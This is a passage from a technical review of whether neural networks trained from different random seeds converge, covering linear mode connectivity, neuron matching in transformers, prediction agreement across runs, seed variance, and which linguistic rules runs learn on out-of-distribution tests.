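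Rotating everything the layers write to the residual stream, and reversing the rotation wherever they read from it, leaves the network's function unchanged. Rotating a ReLU's input and reversing the rotation on its output generally does change the function, because ReLU acts on each number separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) a quarter turn first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and reversing the rotation then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

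Attention heads have two more symmetries. Their order does not matter, because the layer adds up their outputs. Inside a head, attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix M and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves this product unchanged. In one dimension, for example, every query could be doubled and every key halved. Some ways of encoding word positions restrict the choice of M. The value and output matrices allow a similar change.

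Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used rotations and reorderings to match small vision transformers trained from different seeds, and two small language models of the GPT-2 type. Their best method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then treats the symmetry transformations as adjustable. At each step it blends the two networks in a random proportion between 40:60 and 60:40, measures the loss of the blend on training data, and changes the transformations to lower it. These are the barriers on test data:

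| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotations | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotations | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations made the difference between a substantial barrier and none in the vision models. The language models still had a barrier.

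### Larger models and what their pairs have in common

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the search to much larger models. They also learned the invertible maps inside heads, and transformed both networks instead of one. Transforming both lowered the barrier for the language model Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. Li and Shen prove that a single transformation of one network can always achieve the same result, so the improvement presumably came from an easier search.

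Their networks were public models, and none of the pairs isolates the effect of a seed:

| Pair | Known difference | No matching | Weight matching | Dual matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (images) | Only one saw a larger image collection first | 6.57 | 6.50 | 0.82 |
| ViT-L (images) | Separate public releases | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | Duplicates removed from one model's text | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
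| Pythia-1B | As for Pythia-160M | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | As for Pythia-160M | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace 1.8B | Different text collections | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | Separate public versions | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Li and Shen do not state whether any pair shared its starting weights. Differences in training data should make the networks harder to connect, so low barriers are more impressive here than they would be between networks that differed only in seed. But we cannot tell from these pairs how changing the seed alone affects a model of this size.

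They describe the Pythia-160M barrier as "near zero", which is generous, because a barrier of 0.18 raises perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's prediction error, by about 20%. For OLMo-7B, perplexity rises from about 11 at the ends of the path to 52 in the middle. ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy stays above 69% along the whole path, compared with 85.8% and 83.0% at its two ends. These results are much better than those of unmatched blends, some of which guess almost at random, but only Pythia-70M, with a barrier of 0.06, comes close to linear mode connectivity.

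### Whether the search makes the path

Learned matching is trained on the same quantity that the barrier measures. It uses only symmetries, so it cannot change what either original network computes, but it can change what every blend between them computes. For Pythia-160M, the rotation and the maps inside heads contain up to about 1.5 million adjustable numbers per network. The reordering experiments on untrained networks had far less freedom and still produced a working classifier.

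Theus and colleagues' experiments include several partial safeguards. They measured barriers on test images, which rules out a path that works only on memorised examples, but not one that the search trained to do the task. When the search started from an arbitrary alignment, a barrier remained after 15 epochs. When it started from weight matching, which had already roughly aligned the networks, the barrier vanished within one or two epochs. Learned matching then left the reorderings essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation.

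The best evidence comes from weight matching alone, which lowered the CIFAR-10 barrier from 1.69 to 0.36. Weight matching doesn't use the data or the loss, so the reduction must reflect some similarity already present in the weights. The larger models provide no such evidence, because weight matching left their barriers almost as high as before, and slightly higher for Pythia-1B. Nearly all of their improvement therefore came from optimising the loss.

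The search most likely also adapted the larger models' blends to Wikipedia's style. Li and Shen optimised the language models' paths on text from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barriers on other WikiText articles. The two Pythia-6.9B models had perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0. A matched blend with only 10% of one model had a perplexity of 9.7, better than either model, while the same blend without matching had a perplexity of 16.2.

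A direct control would run the same search on networks known to work differently. For example, one could train two image classifiers to equal accuracy, one relying on colour and the other on shape, and test whether learned matching also removes the barrier between them. Another control would match a trained network to an untrained one to measure how much the search alone can achieve. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report a test of this kind.

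Matching several networks at once would help too. If neuron 5 in network A corresponds to neuron 9 in B, and that neuron corresponds to neuron 2 in C, then neuron 2 in C should correspond to neuron 5 in A. Searching separately for each pair may not produce consistent matches. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes a method that guarantees consistency by mapping every network into one common arrangement. If many networks matched this way had low barriers between them, it would be harder to attribute the low barriers to a search fitted to each pair. Theus and colleagues cite evidence that weight matching gives more consistent results across several networks than methods that optimise the loss.

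### Low loss along the line and different rules

Even a low-loss path found without a search would not show that two networks follow the same rule. The two-input network with k = 1, whose inputs always both equal 1 in training, is a counterexample. With weights (1, 0) it relies only on the first input, and with weights (0, 1) only on the second. At every point on the straight line between these settings, the weights add up to 1, so the loss is zero. The two networks are therefore in the same basin by any definition in use, yet for the input (1, 0) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

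With k = 3, the networks that relied on opposite inputs did have a barrier between them. A barrier can therefore indicate that two networks use different rules, but the absence of one does not show that they use the same rule. The same is true of circuits, because the loss depends only on outputs. Rotations further complicate comparisons between language models, whose features may point in different directions in different runs and still serve the same function.

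Tests on other tasks confirm that blended models can lose abilities even when average loss on Wikipedia text shows only a low barrier. Li and Shen gave the language models multiple-choice questions not used in the search. On science questions, the original Pythia-410M scored 81.5% and the matched blend 60.0%. On elementary science questions from a second test, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 35.7%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, one mostly on the first 50 classes and the other mostly on the last 50. After weight matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original. The two originals must have been good at different things, and matching let the merged network use the strengths of both.

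### Twins that matching could not reconnect

Matching can join independent transformers, but it failed to join the ResNet-20 twins of Kwok and colleagues, whose starting weights were almost identical. This seems odd, because twins should be at least as similar as independently initialised networks. The matching method may partly explain the difference. Kwok and colleagues used weight matching, which removes barriers between independent ResNet-20s only when the networks are extremely wide, and leaves a barrier even between small vision transformers.

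Twins may also have less to gain from reordering. If their neurons keep the roles they were already drifting towards at the start, the neurons are already in matching order, and any barrier between the twins has another cause. Independent networks start with their neurons in unrelated orders, so reordering can help align them. If both kinds of pair also differ in ways that reordering cannot fix, we would expect it to help independent networks slightly and twins not at all.

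To settle the matter, one could train small vision transformers like those of Theus and colleagues and run the same search, with the same amount of computation, on four sets of pairs:

- a network and a randomly reordered and rotated copy of itself
- twins whose starting weights differ in a single number
- networks from unrelated seeds
- networks trained to rely on different rules, such as colour and shape

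The disguised copies would show whether the search can find a path known to exist. If the search also connected the twins and the unrelated networks, but not the colour and shape networks, the early push to the twins would mostly have determined which of several equivalent copies of one basin each twin reached. If it connected the colour and shape networks too, a zero barrier after learned matching would not indicate whether two networks use the same rule. If only the disguised copies were connected on data not used in the search, the twins would have reached different solutions in the second sense. Repeating the twin experiment with ResNet-20s of increasing width, matched both by weights and by loss, would show how much of the original failure came from the networks being narrow and how much from the matching method.

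## Many runs compared by their predictions on ordinary data

Networks can be compared by their predictions without matching their neurons. Researchers give every network the same N inputs and record the probability it assigns to each of C classes. The probabilities for one input add up to 1, so the record contains N(C − 1) independent numbers, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Copies of a network that differ only in the order of their neurons have identical records, and networks with different architectures can also be compared. The results concern the third sense of sameness, whether networks make the same predictions on ordinary data.

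### One surface for thousands of runs

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) compares 2,296 training runs on CIFAR-10. The researchers started 3,120 runs and excluded about a quarter that failed to train properly. The runs covered six architectures, three optimisers and three batch sizes, with and without weight decay, and with and without random changes to the images. Each combination of settings used ten seeds for the starting weights. About 70 snapshots per run gave 151,407 sets of predictions.

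They measured how far apart two networks' predictions were by the Bhattacharyya distance. If the networks give an image the probabilities p and q, the distance for that image is

−ln Σ √(p_c q_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. The overall distance is the average over all images. With two classes, the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and itself is 0, and the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training usually starts near "ignorance", where every class has the same probability, and heads towards "truth", where the correct class has probability 1. With ten classes these two points are 1.15 apart.

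Mao and colleagues then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved the distances between all the snapshots. Three dimensions captured 76% of the variation in distances on the training images and 63% on the test images. Fifty dimensions captured 98% and 95%. In a smaller study of ImageNet, with 792 snapshots, three dimensions captured 84%. But a few dimensions could not describe the runs' paths through weight space, even when the runs differed only in their starting weights, and each additional start made the description worse.

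Because some runs learn faster than others, the researchers compared snapshots that had made equal progress from ignorance to truth. Architecture accounted for most of the differences between paths, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Weight decay and changes to the images usually mattered little. Runs with different starting weights followed very similar paths at about the same speed. Some networks first learned random labels, which moved them far from ignorance, but their paths merged soon after they began training on the true labels.

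### Different routes on the same surface

A shared surface is a weaker finding than a shared path or a shared endpoint. Suppose CIFAR-10's training images form two groups, and a network's predictions depend only on a and b, the probabilities it gives to the correct class in each group. All possible predictions then lie on a two-dimensional surface. One run might learn the first group first, so that (a, b) goes from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 0.1) and then (1, 1), while another learns the second group first and goes through (0.1, 1). The runs share a surface and an endpoint but not a path. If both stop after learning one group, their endpoints differ too, and each makes mistakes on the images the other has learned.

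In the runs of Mao and colleagues, networks with different starting weights followed similar paths on a shared surface. But the map covers the whole of training, so its largest distances are between early and late snapshots. Runs that fitted the training images ended within 0.02 of truth, so their final predictions on those images had to be almost identical. The test images are more informative, since some runs ended as far as 0.58 from truth. Networks of the same architecture made similar mistakes on them, but three dimensions leave out much of the variation. The omitted variation could easily include disagreements on a tenth of the test images, like those between the networks that started one bit apart.

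Mao and colleagues suggest that the surface is simple because networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard images last, which would fit the theory of a common learning order. A map built from only four reference points (ignorance, truth, and average predictions from early and late in training) preserved the distances about as well as the original map. The shared start near ignorance is only part of the cause. In a test on synthetic data, ten dimensions captured 87% of the variation when networks started near ignorance and 85% when they started from ten different places.

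### Lucky seeds and limited test sets

Training runs that use the same recipe usually differ a little in test accuracy. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) investigated whether the runs with higher scores really produce better networks. Jordan trained 60,000 ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, changing only the seed, which controlled all the random choices. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.

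Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so a lucky seed did not produce a noticeably better network.

The runs behaved almost as if each image had its own biased coin. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If run i's errors are independent across n images, with error rate εᵢ on image i, the variance of test accuracy is

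(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, compared with an observed 0.149. From the difference, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. About 95% of the variance in test scores therefore came from the limited size of the test set. After 4 epochs the same estimate was 0.52 points, so runs differed in quality early on and became nearly equal by the end.

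Runs of equal quality can still make different predictions. Jordan connects the coin-like behaviour to calibration across runs. For example, among images that 30% of runs classify as cats, about 30% are cats. Earlier work had used this property to explain why two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong. The networks of Summers and Dinneen fit this pattern, with error rates near 10% and disagreement on 10.6% of images.

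The near-independence of errors also makes it unlikely that the runs branched into two common types that behaved very differently on many test images. Suppose half of all runs followed one rule and got each of two images right 70% of the time, while the other half followed another rule and got each right 30% of the time. Each image would have an overall accuracy of 50%, but 29% of runs would get both right, instead of the 25% expected from independent errors. Among about 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points. This comparison would not detect a type that appeared in only 1% of runs, because such a type could change the share of runs that got both images right by at most 1 point.

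Unstable training is an exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The estimated real variation in quality was 0.21 and 2.08 points, so almost all the larger model's variation was real. Raising the image classifier's learning rate from 0.5, the best value tested, to 1 also increased the real variance about fivefold.

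### Fifty language models

Language models are a harder test of agreement because many different words can follow most passages. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed set both the starting weights and the composition of the batches, so comparing the runs cannot separate their effects.

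Models of the same size trained from different seeds had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but their individual answers were less similar. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for identical answers), peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of questions.

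van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' activity. Their scores rose and levelled off at similar times in different runs. This suggests that the runs encode similar information, but the method does not establish that they compute it in the same way.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their predictions also differed unusually strongly from those of other seeds. Failures can be more common with other training recipes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight language-model runs that differed only in starting weights and data order. Five reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other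 three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The seed can therefore determine whether a run trains successfully, even when the successful runs perform about equally well.

### When runs agree and on which words

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size through training. For 4,662 tokens of text, they compared the full lists of next-token probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

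KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

which is zero when two runs give the same probabilities. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What the models predict | How runs change relative to one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Nearly the same probability for every token | Hardly at all |
| 16–256 | Each token's overall frequency, mostly ignoring context | They quickly become more alike |
| 256–2,000 | Tokens that depend on context | They quickly become less alike |
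| From 2,000 | Better use of context | Larger models slowly become more alike |

The loss fell almost continuously, so during the third phase the runs' predictions moved closer to the data but further from one another. For example, suppose the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and the vocabulary has four words. If two runs give every word 25%, the KL divergence between them is 0 and each has an average loss of 1.39. If one run then gives "tea" 70% and "coffee" 30%, and the other does the reverse, each run's loss falls to 0.78 but the divergence between them rises to 0.34.

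The last phase began at about the time when induction heads form, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may help stabilise training, but the only evidence is the timing. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. The largest models reconverged, even though the sample included seed 3, one of the two outliers at that size.

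Runs agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", "she" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions ended further apart than at initialisation, when all models gave nearly uniform predictions. A regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported both patterns. The seed may have more influence on predictions of rare words because the training text contains too few examples to determine when they should appear.

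The timing of the early phases is less certain because the learning rate was still warming up. But the rise in disagreement and the later recovery also appeared when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and in the MultiBERT language models.

### Traces of the seed after training

A trained model can also keep a faint trace of its starting weights. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models from four initialisation seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order. They gave each model random inputs before and after training and compared which inputs most favoured or disfavoured certain outputs.

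The rank correlation was about 0.006, so the two rankings put about 50.3% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A statistical test that combined many outputs and inputs still linked all four trained models to their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01. It found no link between any trained model and another model's starting weights.

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, explain where the trace comes from. An untrained transformer with 1.2 billion weights chose one particular token after 10.2% of random sequences, although its vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Another seed favoured a different token. In a simplified network, the cause is that ReLU removes negative values, which gives every neuron a positive average. These averages form a pattern common to all inputs, and the activity for two unrelated inputs has a cosine similarity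 of about 1/π, or 0.32. Untrained attention then roughly averages the T positions in a sequence. This preserves the common pattern but cancels much of the rest, which raises the similarity to

T/(T + π − 1)

or about 0.98 for T = 128. The random weights determine the common direction, and so which tokens the model favours.

Both experiments used random inputs, so neither shows that the trace affects how a model handles ordinary text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) give more direct evidence in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They could identify which model had generated a text even when the models had the same training data, and found that a difference in random seeds could be enough to make the models distinguishable.

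Some hidden patterns in a model's output are not specific to its seed, however. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preferences from seemingly unrelated training data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this can happen without the two models sharing starting weights, data order, training text or architecture, whereas earlier work had suggested that the starting weights must match.

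### How much agreement can establish

Two networks compute different functions if they clearly disagree on even one input. If they agree on every input tested, we can only put an upper limit on how often they disagree on similar inputs. For example, if two classifiers agree on all of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of such images. They may still reach their answers by different computations.

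The limit also doesn't indicate which images the networks still disagree on. If a colour rule and a shape rule give different answers on only one image in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 images would contain no such image about nine times out of ten, so networks using the two rules would usually appear identical. Images that are rare in the test set may be common where a network is later used. Jordan estimated that the real accuracy of 1,000 ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their seed varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches.

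## Many runs compared on unfamiliar inputs

Two rules can look identical on an ordinary test set if they disagree on few of its inputs. Researchers therefore build tests using only inputs on which the rules disagree. If one rule is always right, runs that follow it score 100% and runs that follow the other score 0%. These tests address the fourth sense of sameness, the rule a network follows on unfamiliar data. They can only separate rules that researchers have thought of, so two runs that both score 100% may still disagree on other inputs.

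### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model had to decide whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

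The runs were very similar on ordinary pairs. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A model using it would wrongly infer from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so the worst runs applied the shortcut every time and even the best were unreliable.

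The runs behaved alike on some unfamiliar inputs. When the first sentence was passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor") and the second reversed its meaning ("The student stopped the doctor"), all 100 runs made the same mistake, and none scored above 4%.

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random choices determine where a network ends up. They expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. They also cite an earlier experiment by Liška and colleagues (2018), in which only a few of 5,000 recurrent networks succeeded in combining learned steps in new ways.

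### Groups of runs in separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for those minima by measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the straight lines between the same 100 networks. Runs that did badly on the word-overlap pairs were mostly connected to one another, and so were runs that did better, but barriers separated the two groups.

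Juneja and colleagues sorted the runs into groups using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. The ordinary barrier gave weaker groups. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both ends and at the midpoint, but dips to 0.3 a quarter and three quarters of the way along. The ordinary barrier is 0, because the loss never rises above its value at the ends. But the loss rises by 0.2 between the two dips, so the convexity gap is 0.2.

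The sorting produced these two groups:

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 88 | 12 |
| Average accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the split by behaviour and the split by connectivity as essentially equivalent, but the figures support a weaker claim. No run in the smaller group scored above about 16% on the word-overlap pairs, but scores within the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points. The averages and standard deviations imply that group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance across the 100 runs. Juneja and colleagues also note that runs in the larger group that lay near the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group.

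The smaller group might contain slightly worse networks, since it did worse on ordinary pairs too. The gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations of the larger group, is wider on ordinary pairs (2.5) than on word-overlap pairs (1.9). The best evidence against this explanation is that the smaller group tended to do better on pairs that test another shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied every complete clause inside it. A network using it would wrongly infer from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. A network has to recognise clauses to use this shortcut, so the smaller group seems to have treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

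Juneja and colleagues tried weight matching within each attention head, and the best match left every neuron where it was. This is unsurprising because the networks share their pretrained weights, and it doesn't show whether rotations would have lowered the barriers. Curved paths with nearly constant loss on ordinary data joined the two groups, but the loss on word-overlap pairs rose to a peak along them. Even along a connected path, then, low loss on ordinary data did not determine which rule a network followed.

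The pattern was less clear on two other tasks. In 100 runs on recognising duplicate questions, there were again two groups, but they scored similarly on a test with scrambled word order, averaging 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100. In 48 runs on judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one run lay outside the main basin, and it did better than the others on unfamiliar kinds of sentence. Those 48 runs differed only in data order, so even runs with identical starting weights can end up in different basins.

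### Two rules for forming a question

BERT learns a great deal about English before fine-tuning begins, which makes it hard to trace where a rule came from. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, instead trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English with 72 words. One task was to turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. Two rules fit the training examples:

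- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it stands.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

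In the first statement, "does" is both the first auxiliary and the main one. In the second, the clause "who doesn't sing" comes between the subject and its verb, so the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". Every training question was like the first, and every question in the out-of-distribution test was like the second. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on that test, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

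The other task was to put a sentence into the present tense. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb becomes "smiles" if it agrees with its subject and "smile" if it agrees with the nearest noun. In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural.

Qin and colleagues used 50 seeds for each training set in their main experiments and trained the networks for 300,000 steps. All the training sets led to perfect accuracy on ordinary questions.

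### Complex sentences and the choice of rule

Besides forming questions, the networks had to copy statements. The copied statements could include sentences with a clause between subject and verb, which linguists call centre-embedded, because copying one doesn't reveal how to turn it into a question. The alternative was right-branching sentences, in which any extra clause comes at the end. Changing only the copied statements changed the rule that networks used for questions:

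| Copied statements | Accuracy on questions that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| None | No run above 75% |
| Only centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Consistently 0%, the linear rule |
| Only right-branching | About 25%, close to guessing |

Copying can have this effect because a language model learns to predict every word, including those of the original statement. After "My unicorn that the dogs do follow", the next auxiliary must be "does" because the subject is "unicorn", even though "dogs" is nearer. A network that keeps track of the main clause predicts such words better, and can use the same information to form questions.

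Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found evidence that fits this account. They compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, and only language modelling consistently led networks to learn the hierarchical rule. Networks trained to predict the finished question but not the words of the statement often failed to learn it.

The tense task gave a similar result, except that the networks' preference depended on the training mixture only for right-branching test sentences. On centre-embedded sentences, they preferred the hierarchical rule whatever the mixture. A run can therefore apply one rule to some kinds of sentence and another to others.

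### Runs that commit and runs that oscillate

Many runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured each network's out-of-distribution accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes between measurements. Over 150 intervals, a run that changes its rule once, jumping from 0% to 100%, has an average change of only 0.7 points, whereas a run that keeps alternating between 20% and 80% has an average change of 60 points.

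On the question task, the stable runs ended with scores of either 0% or 100% in every mixture of centre-embedded and right-branching statements. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100%. Unstable runs ended in between and were most common in the more balanced mixtures. The split between 0% and 100% was clear only after Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs.

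Part of this link could be automatic, because a network that applies one rule with confidence is unlikely to fluctuate much. But a run can also be stable without following either rule throughout. Qin and colleagues produced such runs by reducing the diversity of the training sentences, which they measured by counting distinct syntax trees. "My dog chases the cat" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one.

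The number of training examples stayed the same while the number of trees varied. With few trees, training was stable, but networks applied the hierarchical rule only to sentences structured like those in training. With an intermediate number, many runs oscillated. With many trees, more runs consistently followed one rule, scoring above 95% or below 5%.

Diversity also explains the last two rows of the table above. Right-branching statements are all so similar that networks trained only on them learned neither rule reliably. Making 1% of the statements centre-embedded added enough variety, but the other 99% still favoured the linear rule. In these experiments, the diversity of the sentences determined whether a run settled on one rule, and their complexity mostly determined which one.

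The runs came to use different rules only after the training loss levelled off. In 30 runs on the original question data, the training loss, ordinary accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy developed similarly up to that point, when every run scored 0% on the questions that separate the rules. Some runs later began to use the hierarchical rule, often with large swings. This delayed change is called structural grokking.

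### A tree rule without a tree inside

The hierarchical rule refers to a sentence's syntax tree, but a network can follow it without building a tree. Consider this procedure:

*If "who" or "that" comes before the first auxiliary, move the second auxiliary. Otherwise, move the first.*

It gives the right question for both unicorn sentences. It fails when one clause sits inside another, as in "My unicorn who the dogs that do wait don't like does move", where the main auxiliary is the third. Test sentences with only one clause attached to the subject would not reveal the difference. Two runs that score 100% may therefore use different internal computations, which would make them the same in the fourth sense but not in the fifth.

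Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside single networks. By removing different sets of attention heads, they obtained one smaller network that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. Both smaller networks were present throughout training, even when the full network mostly followed one rule. Two runs with opposite behaviour could therefore contain similar parts and differ mainly in which parts have more influence on the output.

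### Two peaks in addition, counting and multiple choice

In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025; retitled *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* in its 2026 revision), Zhao, Qin and colleagues looked for similar splits in other abilities. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that mostly succeeded.

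Such peaks can make an ability seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Network size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Medium | 30% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Large | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Very large | 90% | 90% | 81.5% |

Someone who trains one network of each size will probably see a jump from 5% to 90%, even though the average rises gradually. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for addition. But the second peak did appear abruptly. When they widened the network from one attention head per layer to two, some runs immediately did very well, and there was no intermediate size at which all runs did moderately well.

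Scoring whole answers could have created the peaks artificially. A network that gets each digit right with probability 0.9 gets all 40 digits right only 1.5% of the time. With a probability of 0.99 this rises to 67%, and with 0.999 to 96%. Small differences between runs could therefore turn into large differences in score. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with measures that change smoothly with the network's probabilities, including one based on the loss. The two peaks remained for both addition and a counting task, though for counting the failed runs were more spread out.

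Zhao and colleagues tested the counting networks, which had been trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers, on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds per network size. Over part of the size range, wider networks had lower average accuracy because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 80 seeds per condition, the half-billion-weight model's scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, formed separate peaks. The peaks remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and the loss also revealed groups among low-scoring runs that were not visible in accuracy. The training loss had only one smooth peak.

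This is weaker evidence about tiny differences at initialisation, because two layers had entirely new weights. The peaks also may not correspond to different rules. Answering MMLU questions takes both knowledge and the ability to reply in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement on this test to learning the format. A low-scoring model may have had the knowledge but not yet learned the format. The training mixture also contained multiple-choice questions, so the test was less unfamiliar than the longer sums.

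### Starting weights or data order

Neither Qin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately. In the grammar experiments, every new seed changed both. The results show that chance can determine which rule a trained network follows, but not that the starting weights alone can.

Both papers cite a 2020 fine-tuning study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that starting weights and data order contributed about equally to variation in performance. The study measured accuracy on held-out examples, not which rule each network learned. To isolate the effect of the starting weights, one could train pairs of question networks on the same data in the same order, with a single starting weight changed between them, as in the one-bit experiment on image classifiers. If some pairs learned opposite rules, a tiny difference at initialisation would be enough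 to change the rule a network learns.

### Whether the groups come from branching points

Finished networks can fall into two groups without a branching point, because runs on the same route can differ in timing. Suppose every run eventually switches from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, with the same chance of switching at each step and an average wait of 300,000 steps. If training stops at 300,000 steps, 63% of runs will have switched and 37% will not, so the scores will have two peaks. By 600,000 steps, 86% will have switched.

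This possibility is realistic for the question task, because the runs on the original data all passed through the linear rule. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained question networks for 600,000 steps, and some still scored 0%. A difference in timing is therefore less likely to explain all the variation, although a few runs could be very slow. The oscillating runs kept moving between behaviours, which fits poorly with a single irreversible choice.

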